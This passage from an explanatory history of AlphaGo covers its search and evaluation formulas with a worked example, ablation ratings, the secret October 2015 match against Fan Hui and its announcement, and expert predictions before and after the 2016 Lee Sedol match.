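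AlphaGo used C = 5, while *Learning to Play* notes that most earlier Go programs used less than 0.75. The numbers are not quite comparable, because the formulas differ and P is usually a small fraction. But AlphaGo still explored a good deal, which was practical because the policy network kept it from exploring hundreds of pointless moves.

For the evaluation, AlphaGo consulted both the value network and a rollout. The survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives the formula as

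V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z,

where v is the output of the value network, z is the result of one game played to the end with the fast rollout policy, and λ sets the balance. AlphaGo used λ = 0.5, which gives them equal weight.

When its search time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried in the most simulations rather than the one with the highest average result, because a high average after a few tries may be luck.

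The search used the original policy network, trained on human games, because it worked better with that network than with the improved one. This was despite the improved network winning four out of five games against the original. DeepMind suggested that the human games had taught the original network to spread its probabilities over several promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on the move it rated best. A search needs a good list of candidates, and it can find the best of them itself. *Learning to Play* still finds the choice surprising and calls for more work on the reasons. Because of this choice, self-play contributed to AlphaGo's moves in October 2015 only through the value network.

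Much of the engineering went into speed. Evaluating a position with the networks takes far longer than with a handwritten formula, so AlphaGo queued positions for the GPUs while its ordinary processors continued searching the tree and running rollouts. On a single machine, it ran 40 searches of the same tree in parallel on 48 processors and 8 GPUs. The program temporarily counted each unfinished simulation as a loss, so that other searches were less likely to follow the same path. The version that played Fan Hui was larger and ran on many machines.

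### One simulation, with invented numbers

Suppose AlphaGo is playing Black, it is Black's turn, and AlphaGo has run 100 simulations from the current position. All the numbers in this example are invented, except C = 5 and λ = 0.5. All 100 simulations started with one of three moves. The policy network gives those three moves 90 percent of its probability and spreads the other 10 percent so thinly over the remaining legal moves that each of them scores below 0.5.

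| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.60 × 10 / 71 = 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Side | 0.20 | 24 | 0.20 | 5 × 0.20 × 10 / 25 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Centre | 0.10 | 6 | −0.20 | 5 × 0.10 × 10 / 7 = 0.71 | 0.51 |

The policy network gives the corner move a much higher probability, and most of the simulations have started there. But the side move has led to better positions on average, and it now has the highest score, so simulation 101 starts with it. The program then chooses White's reply by the same formula, with the values reversed because White wants Black to lose. Suppose this reply leads to a position at the edge of the tree.

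The value network gives the new position v = 0.30, which is a 65 percent chance of a win for Black. The fast rollout policy plays the game out from there and Black loses, so z = −1. The combined value is

V = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35.

The program adds this value to the record of every move on the path. For the side move, N rises from 24 to 25, and Q falls to (24 × 0.20 − 0.35) / 25 = 0.18. Its score for the next simulation is 0.18 + 5 × 0.20 × √101 / 26 = 0.56. The side move is still ahead of the corner, though by less than before, and will get the next simulation too.

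One lost rollout made a favourable position look bad. Because single simulations are this noisy, the program relies on averages over thousands of them. If simulations keep reaching the edge position, the program adds it to the tree and uses the policy network to assign probabilities to the moves that follow.

If time ran out now, AlphaGo would play the corner move because it has had 70 simulations and the side move 25, even though the side move has the better average. With more time, the side move would probably overtake it in simulations if its average held up.

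### What each part contributed

DeepMind also ran AlphaGo with some of its parts switched off and rated the resulting programs on the Elo scale. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives approximate ratings for several of them and for the commercial version of Crazy Stone. All three AlphaGo versions in the table kept the policy network and differed in how they evaluated positions.

| Program | How it evaluated positions | Approximate Elo |
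|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, complete | Value network and rollouts | Just under 3,000 |
| AlphaGo, without the value network | Rollouts | 2,400 |
| AlphaGo, without rollouts | Value network | 2,200 |
| Crazy Stone | Rollouts | Just under 2,000 |

Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating by roughly 500 points. By the Elo formula, the complete program would be expected to win about 95 percent of its games against the version without it. Removing the rollouts lowered the rating more, by roughly 700 points.

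The version with only the value network did worse than the one with only rollouts, even though the value network predicted results better. This is probably because the two make different kinds of mistake. The value network estimates the outcome of strong play, but only approximately, and it may miss a detail that decides a fight. A rollout scores a finished game exactly, but the play leading there is weak. The search also averages many rollouts, which removes much of their noise, while an error in the value network may recur in every similar position. AlphaGo rated several hundred points higher with both than with either alone.

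The table also suggests that an outsider could have foreseen perhaps half of AlphaGo's lead over the best earlier programs. The version without the value network combined two ideas that were already public, move-predicting networks and tree search, as Facebook's program did. It was more than 400 points stronger than Crazy Stone. The value network, which was not public, added about as much again.

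This split is only a rough guide. Part of the first half came from AlphaGo's hardware, since Crazy Stone had no neural networks to run on eight GPUs. The parts also depended on one another, so removing them in a different order would give a different split. And the ratings come from games between programs, which may exaggerate how much an improvement would help against people.

### What was new

In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, a note on her reinforcement learning course at Cornell University, Dean (2026) calls AlphaGo's components "fairly standard pieces", most of them familiar to her students. She basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program" in a documentary.

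Most of AlphaGo's components were also standard in 2015. Monte Carlo tree search was nine years old, and move-predicting networks for Go had been public for most of a year. Other researchers had already proposed P-UCT. Self-play dated back to Arthur Samuel's draughts program in the 1950s, and TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, had learned to evaluate positions by playing itself. *Learning to Play* concludes that AlphaGo contained "no magic bullet" and that its designers had refined existing methods and made them work together.

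Even the value network had an ordinary design. Zemel, in the university course slides *Lecture 16*, describes it as "just a vanilla conv net" trained by least-squares regression, a standard statistical method. The training data was new. The team used one network to generate 30 million positions with independent results, and from these a second, standard network could learn to evaluate positions, which programmers had failed to write rules for.

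Calling AlphaGo's components standard can make its result look more predictable than it was. Dean's students learn these methods in a course that includes a lecture on AlphaGo, and the program's success is one reason such courses teach them together. In early 2015, a researcher could have known every one of these methods without knowing that a value network would work on the full board, or that it would add 500 points on top of rollouts.

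*Deep Learning & Tree Search*, a set of university course notes, calls AlphaGo the first system to combine deep learning and tree search for superhuman play. This is a fair description of the later versions, but in October 2015 AlphaGo had not yet shown that it could beat the best humans.

AlphaGo also did not use several techniques found in most strong Go programs. It had no library of opening moves, and it did not pool the results of a move across different positions, a common way to get quick early estimates. The policy network gave better early estimates. An engineer improving an existing program step by step might have been slow to drop these techniques.

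Computing power was another obstacle for outsiders. The three training stages used 50 GPUs for three weeks, one day and one week, a total of a little over 200 GPU-weeks, or about four years on a single GPU. This leaves out failed experiments and the 30 million games for the value network. A university group or a hobbyist would have struggled to find that much computing time, while a company like Google could supply it easily. The experts Champandard recalled were right to expect that a concerted effort by a large company would speed up progress.

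### Games against other programs

Before inviting Fan Hui, DeepMind tested AlphaGo in a tournament against the strongest programs available, including Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi. The single-machine version lost one of about 500 games.

A score this lopsided shows that AlphaGo was much stronger than its opponents but is a poor measure of how much stronger. By the Elo formula, one loss in 500 games implies a lead of about 1,080 points and two losses about 960, so a single game changes the estimate by more than 100 points. With no losses, the formula gives no upper limit on the lead.

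Handicap games are more informative because they are closer. DeepMind had AlphaGo give the other programs four free moves at the start, equivalent to four handicap stones, and Google Research reported that it still beat them. On the rough scale from computer-go.info used earlier, the best public programs were at about 5½ dan. A program that could give them four stones and win half its games would be 3½ grades stronger, or 9 dan, level with the top professionals.

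That estimate is probably too high. The other programs all relied on rollouts and tended to misjudge the same kinds of position, so an opponent that judged those positions better could beat them repeatedly in ways that would not work against a professional. DeepMind's own rating graph suggests a lower strength, which *Learning to Play* puts at about professional 5 dan, or 7⅔ on the same scale. Fan Hui was at 6⅔. By either estimate, DeepMind had good reason to expect AlphaGo to beat him, but it had not yet tested the program in a formal match against a professional.

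## The match with Fan Hui and the 110 days of silence

DeepMind invited Fan Hui to its London office for AlphaGo's first formal test against a professional. He was a Chinese player who lived in Bordeaux and had just won the European championship for the third year running. Google Research called him "an elite professional player", which was slightly generous. He was a professional 2 dan, the second-lowest of the nine professional grades, and on computer-go.info's rough scale he was 2⅓ grades below the top professionals.

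### The conditions

*Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond and Manning, 2016) gives a detailed account of the week. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the match. He was on his way to a tournament on the Isle of Man when Jon Diamond, the association's president, rang to ask whether he was free from 5 to 9 October. Diamond would not say why. DeepMind then asked Manning to sign a non-disclosure agreement and told him what the job was only after he had signed.

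To keep the referee independent, DeepMind did not pay him but agreed to sponsor the 2016 London Open, a Go tournament. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui* also mentions sponsorship for the association, partly to thank it for helping to organise the match, so the referee's own association gained from the event. This matters less because DeepMind later published the games, which let other players judge the moves themselves. They had to rely on Manning mainly to confirm that the playing conditions were fair.

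Manning played AlphaGo himself before the match and lost by about 17 points. He thought it clearly had the strength of a dan player but was not convinced it was as good as a professional. It seemed to make a couple of elementary errors, though he was not strong enough to exploit them. He later told *Nature*, in comments that *Scientific American* reprinted, that he had expected Fan Hui to win.

Fan Hui played on an ordinary board, not a screen. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and 5 dan amateur, placed AlphaGo's stones and passed Fan Hui's moves to the computer. Someone else from DeepMind pressed the clock. The program ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

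AlphaGo and Fan Hui played two matches of five games each. In the morning games, each side had one hour, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. A player uses up a period by taking longer than 30 seconds over a move, and loses after using up all three. The afternoon games had only the overtime periods. The *Nature* paper's 5–0 result refers to the morning games, which DeepMind called formal. AlphaGo also won the informal afternoon match, but only by 3–2.

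### The games

| Date | Fan Hui's colour | AlphaGo won by | Turning point, according to Manning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Black | 1.5 points | Fan Hui relaxed, and AlphaGo made a large gain in a corner late in the game |
| 6 October | White | Resignation | Fan Hui failed to punish a mistake in the opening |
| 7 October | Black | Resignation | Fan Hui overreached in a winning position |
| 8 October | White | Resignation | Fan Hui's invasion left him with two weak groups |
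| 9 October | Black | Resignation | Fan Hui wasted a move when AlphaGo threatened to break through his wall |

(Other records of the first game give the margin as 2.5 points. The two common ways of counting a Go score can differ by a point, which may be the reason.)

Manning, whose comments are based on a discussion with Fan Hui and Huang, describes the games as closer than the score suggests. In the second game, AlphaGo chose a corner opening that players had come to regard as better for White, and then made a mistake in it. In the third, AlphaGo gave up a very large corner for too little, and Manning called one of its moves "particularly crass". Fan Hui should then have won with a simpler move. He was so upset by his blunders that he went for a walk to compose himself.

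Fortune (2016) reported that Fan Hui went easy on the program in the first game, though Manning had the impression that he was trying to gauge how well it played. He certainly experimented later in the week. In the fourth game he repeated the first 13 moves of an earlier afternoon game, then varied to see how AlphaGo would reply. He had done much the same against MoGo on the small board in 2009, and he lost both times.

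The narrow margin in the first game is poor evidence that AlphaGo was in danger. Its training depended only on who won, so a half-point win was worth as much as a fifty-point win, and there was nothing to gain by risking a lead for a larger margin. Diamond noticed in the game records that AlphaGo played conservatively when it was confident of being ahead and aggressively when it was behind.

During the week, Fan Hui said he would do better with longer time limits, because AlphaGo played quickly and left him less time to think during its turns. But he won two games at the faster speed and none at the slower. Two losses are too few to show that AlphaGo was weaker in fast games. If it had been equally likely to lose at either speed, both losses would still have come in the faster games about 22 percent of the time.

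AlphaGo won 8–2 over all ten games, which implies a lead of about 240 points under the Elo formula. With so few games, the true lead could have been much smaller or larger, but this estimate is more useful than one based on a clean sweep.

On the day of the announcement, Le Roux (2016) reported in *Game over?* that Hassabis had said AlphaGo "was stronger than perhaps we were expecting". Hassabis did not say what score the team had expected. DeepMind's own tests already pointed to a win, so the team was probably surprised by its size. A program with a 75 percent chance of winning each game would win all five only 24 percent of the time. It would need about an 87 percent chance in each game to have an even chance of winning all five.

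### Who knew, and when

Only a few spectators watched the match, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. One was Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*. He attended as part of the peer-review process and found the match "really chilling to watch", according to Pacific Standard's *The Artificial Intelligence That Solved Go*. The introduction to Chouard (2016), *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, confirms that he saw AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. *Nature* was therefore involved about a month before it formally received the paper.

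| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 5 October 2015 | Manning signs the non-disclosure agreement |
| 5–9 October | AlphaGo plays Fan Hui |
| 21 October | Hassabis tells an interviewer to expect a surprise about Go |
| 11 November | *Nature* receives the paper |
| November | Facebook publishes its paper on darkforest |
| By 21 November | The press reports a version of Hassabis's hint |
| December | Google declines to tell Wired more about it |
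| 5 January 2016 | *Nature* accepts the paper |
| 26 January | Journalists attend a briefing on the result |
| Night of 26 January, California time | Mark Zuckerberg posts about Facebook's Go program |
| 27 January | *Nature* publishes the paper |

Several other people learned of the result before the announcement. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional, commented on the first four games for Manning's report. Lee Sedol had agreed to a March match against AlphaGo, and in a statement for the announcement he said he had heard that the program was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger". The secretary general of the Korean Baduk Association (baduk is the Korean name for Go) had also prepared a statement. Counting the paper's 20 authors, its reviewers and the journalists at the briefing, probably several dozen people in at least three countries knew by 26 January.

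They kept the secret well. The one clear hint that reached the public came from Hassabis.

### The hint and its versions

Dario De Toffoli, a games enthusiast, had known Hassabis since they competed at the first Mind Sports Olympiad in 1997. He interviewed him on 21 October, twelve days after the last game with Fan Hui, and they talked mostly about games. In *Transcript of Demis Hassabis interview with Dario De Toffoli* (De Toffoli, 2015), Hassabis called Go probably "the king of all games" for its beauty, and De Toffoli replied that "maybe we will have a surprise about go". "Yes, we will," said Hassabis. "I think in a few months there will be quite a big surprise."

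He then mentioned that DeepMind was working on AI and that Go was very hard for computers. Later in the interview he promised "some other big announcements" within a few months. A tidied copy of the transcript, *Dario De Toffoli interviews Demis Hassabis* (De Toffoli, 2015), has the hint in the same words.

Hassabis probably had not planned the hint. De Toffoli brought up the surprise, and Hassabis asked only later whether De Toffoli was recording and how he would use the conversation. When De Toffoli said he was recording, Hassabis did not ask him to leave anything out.

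A month later the technology site Re/code published a different version, which the blogger pbokelly quoted on 21 November in *Google DeepMind Founder Says AI Machines Have Beat Board Game Go* (2015). In it, Hassabis smiles and says "I can't talk about it yet" before promising the surprise, and the interviewer is the Royal Society of London rather than De Toffoli. Three days later, the American Go E-Journal relayed this version to American Go players in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He's Cracked Go* (2015).

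The two versions of Hassabis's hint probably come from one interview, though he may have given the same hint in two. The question is almost the same in both, including its slightly unusual English, and so is the rest of the answer. If there was only one interview, either Re/code got the interviewer wrong and added a phrase, or De Toffoli's transcript left the phrase out. An omission is possible because the transcript is rough. For example, it has De Toffoli telling Hassabis that he "solved DeepMind", where De Toffoli must have said "sold".

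The press also disagreed about what the hint meant. Re/code's headline said that machines "have beat" Go. This was a guess, since Hassabis had promised only a surprise, but it was partly right because the program had beaten a 2 dan professional. Two months later, just before DeepMind's announcement, Business Insider reported the same news more cautiously, writing that Hassabis had told the Royal Society that DeepMind was "very close" to a program that could beat the best players.

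Hassabis first made his promise on 21 October, before Facebook published its November paper, so it could not have been a reply to Facebook. In December, Wired reported that Facebook revealed its work on Go and Google "soon unloaded a response", meaning Hassabis's promise. That order is right only for when the public heard the two pieces of news. If Hassabis did repeat the promise to the Royal Society in November, he could have been replying to Facebook then.

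For the same article, Wired asked Rémi Coulom what Google might be about to reveal. Coulom thought it unlikely that Google could so quickly produce a program able to beat the top players, though he expected a significant step in that direction. He had seen Facebook's results, which he called "very spectacular", and thought that combining neural networks with tree search would eventually solve the problem. He was right about the method, and his doubt about the top players was reasonable given the public evidence. The result against Fan Hui would not have refuted that doubt. But Coulom did not know that a program had already beaten a professional, or that DeepMind had a network that could evaluate positions on the full board.

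DeepMind had been open about working on Go, but it kept secret how far the work had progressed. Its researchers had published their move-predicting network in December 2014, and Business Insider reported that Hassabis had said in a 2015 talk at the British Museum that he wanted to build a program that could beat the game.

### Facebook's posts

The night before DeepMind's announcement, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a post about his company's own Go program. In *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go*, he called Go "one of the last games" in which the best humans could still beat the best programs, and added, "We're getting close." He said Facebook had built a program in six months that could move in as little as 0.1 seconds and was as good as systems that had taken years to build.

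Because of the time difference, reports disagree on whether he posted on Tuesday or Wednesday. Inverse places the post on Tuesday night, about twelve hours before Google's news, when it was already Wednesday morning in London. The American Go E-Journal put the AlphaGo story online at 1 p.m. Eastern time (6 p.m. in London) on Wednesday, so *Nature*'s embargo had ended by then. An embargo lets reporters see a paper early if they agree to publish nothing before a set time.

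For those few hours, reporters who had not heard about AlphaGo could still write as though the race to beat the best human players was open. Trusted Reviews' *Facebook trains AI to beat humans at ancient Go board game* said Facebook would be the first company to beat them if its research succeeded.

Inverse had "no doubt" that Zuckerberg knew the announcement was coming. Popular Science's *An Ancient Board Game Sparks New Rivalry Between Google and Facebook* called the timing suspicious. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* (2016) reported, without naming a source, that Facebook might have heard about the announcement in advance and rushed out an update to an existing paper, with typing errors. The Guardian's pseudonymous columnist HAL 90210 (2016), in *No Go*, identified the update as a revision of the November paper and described the post as a failed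 attempt to upstage DeepMind.

None of this proves that Facebook knew. Its program had just come third in the January tournament on KGS, so it had something new to report. But the post came within hours of the announcement, when DeepMind's result was easier to find out about than it had ever been. Journalists had attended the briefing on 26 January, and any of them might have asked Facebook's researchers for a comment. On balance, a leak in the last day or two is more likely than a coincidence, but there is no sign that Facebook knew earlier.

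### Why DeepMind waited

DeepMind said in its announcement that the match had taken place "behind closed doors" but did not explain why it had kept the result quiet. The possible reasons are therefore inferred from the dates and from what the people involved did.

Peer review is the most obvious reason for the silence. The team presumably spent the first 33 days writing the paper, before *Nature* received it. Review and revision took the next 55 days, half of the total, and the paper was published 22 days after it was accepted. This is quick for a scientific journal, and DeepMind could hardly have published in *Nature* much sooner.

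Akpan (2016), in *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world's most complicated board game*, quotes Chouard as saying at the briefing that *Nature* wanted to "stimulate the debate about transparency in artificial intelligence" by publishing the work as peer-reviewed research. This explains why the journal wanted the paper, but not why DeepMind said nothing in the meantime. Publication in a journal did benefit outsiders, who received a description of the method and the moves of the games when they finally heard of the result. A press release in October might not have included these.

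The journal's rules do not fully explain the silence either. *Nature* discourages authors from seeking press coverage before publication, but it lets them post a preprint, a public draft of the paper, during review. Facebook published its own Go paper as a preprint in November, and DeepMind had done the same with its move-predicting network a year earlier. DeepMind could have posted the AlphaGo paper in November too, but it would have lost much of the effect of a single announcement, and Facebook and others would have learned about the value network two and a half months sooner.

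That second drawback is the best argument for rivalry as a motive. Popular Science counted one researcher on Facebook's project and 20 authors on DeepMind's paper, but a small team that already had a policy network and a tree search might have added a value network quickly. But fear of a rival often leads researchers to publish early, because whoever publishes first gets the credit. Rivalry with Facebook's published program also cannot have been the original reason for secrecy, because Manning signed his agreement before the match and Facebook's paper didn't come out until November.

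DeepMind was also preparing to play Lee Sedol. By the time of the announcement it had his agreement, a date in March and a venue in Seoul, so it could publish a surprising result together with the next test of it. The team was still changing the program. Hassabis told Pacific Standard in January that they were tweaking it for March, and when Huang announced the news to a mailing list of Go programmers, he wrote that he was "very busy preparing AlphaGo" (quoted in Persson's 2016 reply). Silence gave the team more time to work without public attention. They are less likely to have wanted to hide AlphaGo's style of play from Lee, because they released the games about six weeks before the match.

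None of these reasons fully explains the secrecy before the first game, when DeepMind had no win to announce. A private match protected it from a public defeat. If Fan Hui had won, DeepMind could have improved the program and tried again, and outsiders might never have heard of the first attempt. Whether or not DeepMind had this in mind, the secrecy affects how much outsiders can infer from the result about AlphaGo's strength, since a company that tests in private can choose which matches to report. The agreement with the referee and the presence of a *Nature* editor make it unlikely that DeepMind had already lost a similar match to another professional, but the public had to take DeepMind's word for that.

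## From the announcement to the Lee Sedol match, January to March 2016

On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui and that in March it would play Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. The win over Fan Hui astonished most people who knew computer Go. Many of them still predicted that Lee would win, but he lost 4–1.

### Reactions to the win over Fan Hui

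Aja Huang told other Go programmers the news on the Computer-go mailing list, where discussion of the paper by Silver and colleagues continued into February. David Fotland thought the advance was as important as the invention of Monte Carlo tree search, and expected several programs of similar strength within a year. Simon Lucas of the University of Essex could not think of another mature, strongly contested problem in AI where a new system had improved so much on the existing ones.

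Some members explained why they had not expected it. Ingo Althöfer, a mathematics professor, had told a colleague almost a year earlier that their research proposal might mention neural networks, "but not as a central topic". He now called this the worst failure of intuition in his mathematical life. Detlef Schmicker had asked a friend with a doctorate in neural networks about using them for Go. The friend thought they would probably not generalise well, but Schmicker tried them anyway. Another member recalled posting in February 2015 about training a network to predict a position's win rate, which is what a value network does. The idea had therefore been public for eight months before the match, although nobody on the list had made it work as DeepMind did.

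Two programmers were less enthusiastic. Petr Baudis, who wrote Pachi, was "very awed" but a little disappointed that the result had needed no new kind of machine-learning model. He attributed much of the success to computing power, though he granted that it is hard to turn extra hardware into playing strength. Hideki Kato, who worked on Zen, asked why people cared so much. He thought AlphaGo still had the old weaknesses of Monte Carlo programs in complicated positions, and that only a very strong opponent could expose them.

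Fan Hui himself was perhaps the most surprised professional. Before the match he had wondered how many handicap stones he could give the program, he said in an interview translated in American Go E-Journal's *Chinese Professionals React to the Historic AlphaGo Win* (2016). Shi Yue, a 9 dan, "couldn't believe it was true". Ke Jie, a world champion, had thought that a computer would never beat humans, or at least not within ten years. After looking at the five games, Shi thought AlphaGo had reached professional level but was still some distance from the top. Ke also placed it below the best players. He could not tell from the moves which player was the machine, but found the games "not that impressive". Myungwan Kim, a 9 dan who analysed the games for the American Go Association, was shocked that the program played like a human professional. He thought it might beat him, but not Lee.

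Officials of the Go associations responded in much the same way. Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in the Associated Press article *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* that Park Chi-moon, vice-president of the Korean Baduk Association, called the result "truly shocking". Thomas Hsiang, vice-president of the International Go Federation, played through the games and found AlphaGo clearly stronger than Fan Hui, but expected Lee Sedol to be a much harder opponent. "Now we're down to Lee Sedol fighting for us," said Andy Okun, president of the American Go Association.

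Jonathan Schaeffer, who in 2014 had thought a win over Go's grand masters might come "soon", said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that the result was not yet a "Deep Blue moment". He said Deep Blue had started regularly beating chess grandmasters in 1989 and took another eight years to beat Kasparov. He expected the same step in Go to take only a year or two. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy with little experience and said he would put his money on Lee, but AlphaGo beat Lee six weeks later.

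Someone could consistently be astonished by the win over Fan Hui and still doubt that AlphaGo could beat Lee. On computer-go.info's rough scale, the best public programs were 3½ grades below the top professionals, and the state of the art had hardly improved in three years. Someone who raised their estimate of it by two grades after the Fan Hui match would still have expected Lee to win.

### Predictions for March

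| Date (2016) | Forecaster | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Hajin Lee, professional and Go official | 50 percent for each side |
| 27 January | Jonathan Schaeffer, computer scientist | Lee Sedol wins |
| 28 January | Myungwan Kim, 9 dan | Lee Sedol wins |
| 29 January | Ke Jie, 9 dan | Lee Sedol wins |
| 29 January | Li Zhe, 6 dan | AI might beat humans "maybe in March, maybe within a year" |
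| 1 February | Petr Baudis, programmer | Lee Sedol wins if he studies computers' weaknesses |
| 22 February | Lee Sedol | Wins 5–0 or 4–1 |
| 22 February | Lee Changho, 9 dan | Lee Sedol wins |
| 22 February | Kang Dongyun, 9 dan | Lee Sedol wins but drops some games |
| 22 February | Yoo Changhyuk, 9 dan and Korean team coach | Lee Sedol wins easily if AlphaGo is no stronger than in October |
| 8 March | Lee Sedol | Wins, but perhaps not 5–0 |

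(The dates are those of publication. The three Korean professionals' comments come from a press release by Google DeepMind (2016).)

Nobody in the table predicted that AlphaGo would win. Li Zhe thought it possible, and only Hajin Lee gave it an even chance. She had earlier questioned, in comments to Manning in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, whether the program was strong enough for the world's top professionals. She seems to have changed her mind because, as she told *Nature*, she had since had "a chance to hear more about AlphaGo" and was amazed at its strength.

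Lee Sedol's confidence also fell as he learned more. On 22 February he said that AlphaGo had been slightly weaker than him in the October games and had not had enough time to improve, but that in a year or two the outcome would be hard to guess. He was still confident three days before the first game, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol confident about upcoming match with AlphaGO* (2016). Someone then explained the algorithm to him, and at the press conference on 8 March he said that AlphaGo might have acquired human intuition "to some extent" and that he should be a little more nervous, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reported. He also said there that he might lose a game through a human mistake, according to Yoon (2016), in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m*. He accepted that computers would eventually beat human players, as the Associated Press's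 Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Go master*.

Ke Jie may have given AlphaGo less than a 5 percent chance against Lee. The figure is third-hand, from a blog comment that Darren Cook, a member of the mailing list, passed on, and it is unclear whether it was for one game or the whole match. If Ke meant the match, he was giving AlphaGo at most about a 19 percent chance in each game, since a player with that chance wins three or more games out of five about 5 percent of the time.

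DeepMind was cautious in public. David Silver told *Nature* that he had not bet any money on AlphaGo, though the team would be "very disappointed" to lose. The copy of the February press release on the British Go Association's website ends with questions that reporters might ask. One of them, intended for the Korean Baduk Association, gives DeepMind's expected chance of winning as 50:50. The figure is not attributed to anyone at DeepMind by name, and a company may prefer to sound modest before a match. But the figure matches Hajin Lee's estimate, and both are well above what the other professionals thought.

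### The result

AlphaGo and Lee played five even games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March for a $1 million prize. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods, so Lee had twice as much main time as Fan Hui. AlphaGo won every game except the fourth, and all five ended in resignation. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes the last game as close until the very end.

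Lee Sedol had predicted that he would win 4–1, but AlphaGo won by that score. Under Ke Jie's supposed estimate, AlphaGo would win at least four games in only about one match in 180. If both sides had an equal chance in every game, it would do so in 6 of the 32 possible sequences of results, or 19 percent of matches. The result is therefore strong evidence against Ke's figure but only weak evidence against Hajin Lee's.

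Hassabis also described the victory as a milestone reached a decade early. Coulom's 2014 estimate of "maybe ten years" is better compared with this match than with the Fan Hui match, and by that measure AlphaGo was about eight years early.

Professionals changed their minds quickly. After the first game, Cho Hanseung said that AlphaGo had improved greatly since October, and Michael Redmond, who commentated on the match in English, found its play more aggressive. According to The News Nigeria's *Man v Machine* (2016), Ke Jie admitted that he had underestimated the program before the first game, but he still thought it was no match for him.

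### What DeepMind had changed since October

The forecasters had studied games that were five months old when Lee's match began. DeepMind had kept training AlphaGo in the meantime, but it did not describe the changes until the following year, when *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared the version that beat Fan Hui (AlphaGo Fan) with the one that beat Lee (AlphaGo Lee).

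The most important change was probably in the training data for the value network. The team now used fast games that the whole program, including search, played against itself. Earlier training games had come from the policy network playing itself without search. The whole program was stronger and made fewer blunders, so the side with the better position won more often. This gave the value network better data, and the better value network made the whole program stronger. The team then generated new games with the stronger program and trained again, repeating this cycle several times.

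DeepMind also made both networks larger and trained them for longer. It replaced the 176 GPUs with 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks, which let the program evaluate positions faster during a game. The basic design stayed the same, so readers of the January *Nature* paper knew nearly everything about how AlphaGo Lee worked, but not how strong it was.

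Silver and colleagues rate AlphaGo Fan at 3,144 and AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 on the Elo scale. (The lower figure of just under 3,000 given earlier was for AlphaGo on a single machine.) The difference is 595 points, so AlphaGo Lee's expected score against AlphaGo Fan is

1 / (1 + 10^(−595/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.033) = 0.97.

The March version would win about 97 games out of 100 against the October version, and would win all five games of a match about 85 percent of the time. The formula printed in the 2017 paper has e instead of the 10 used here, which would give only 82 games out of 100. That looks like a slip, because the paper also equates a 200-point lead with a 75 percent chance of winning, which is true only with 10.

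DeepMind also measured the difference in handicap stones. Okun (2017), in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*, reported that Silver revealed some of these results at a conference in China in May 2017. In *AlphaGo second paper released*, the forum user pookpooi quotes a later answer in which Silver said that AlphaGo Lee, the March version, had beaten AlphaGo Fan, the October version, while giving it three stones. On computer-go.info's scale, three stones are worth 2½ grades. DeepMind's own graph had put AlphaGo Fan at about 7⅔ dan, which would put AlphaGo Lee above 10 dan, more than a full grade beyond the best humans.

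That is hard to reconcile with Lee's win in the fourth game and the close fifth game, and it shows the main problem with ratings based on games between programs. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee had similar networks and probably misjudged similar positions, so the handicap between them, like the one AlphaGo gave other programs in 2015, may overstate the difference against people. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this "self-play bias". To correct for it, they included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, without which AlphaGo's ratings came out unrealistically high.

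The correction is based on only ten games against humans. The rest of the ratings come from a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move, far less than in Seoul. The true gap between the two versions could easily differ from 595 by 100 points or more. Even with a 400-point gap, AlphaGo Lee would be expected to score 91 percent against the other version.

### Whether the doubters had good reason

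Lee Sedol's own rating on this scale was roughly 3,600. AlphaGo Fan, at 3,144, would have an expected score of about 7 percent against him and would win a five-game match about once in 350 attempts. This suggests that the professionals judged the October program rather well when they said that a player of its strength would lose to Lee. AlphaGo Lee, at 3,739, would have an expected score of about 69 percent, but that figure is partly circular because the rating already includes the match in Seoul.

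They had found faults in its play. Myungwan Kim thought that AlphaGo did not understand the value of sente, the initiative a player gains by making a move the opponent must answer, and that it would need a handicap against Lee. He said in SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo “plays just like a human,” says top ranked Go player* (2016) that a win in March was "not going to happen" unless AlphaGo improved significantly. Kang Dongyun saw huge mistakes in standard sequences and could not understand how a computer could make them.

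One member of the mailing list objected that AlphaGo's weak-looking moves revealed little about its strength. It had won all five formal games, so nobody could put an upper limit on how strong it was, and such a move does no harm if the player stays ahead. This is a fair point about the closing stages of a won game, but another member replied that, according to Kim, AlphaGo had been behind for most of the first game. It could hardly have been protecting a lead then. Kato thought the two informal games AlphaGo lost would be much more informative, and wondered why Google had not published them.

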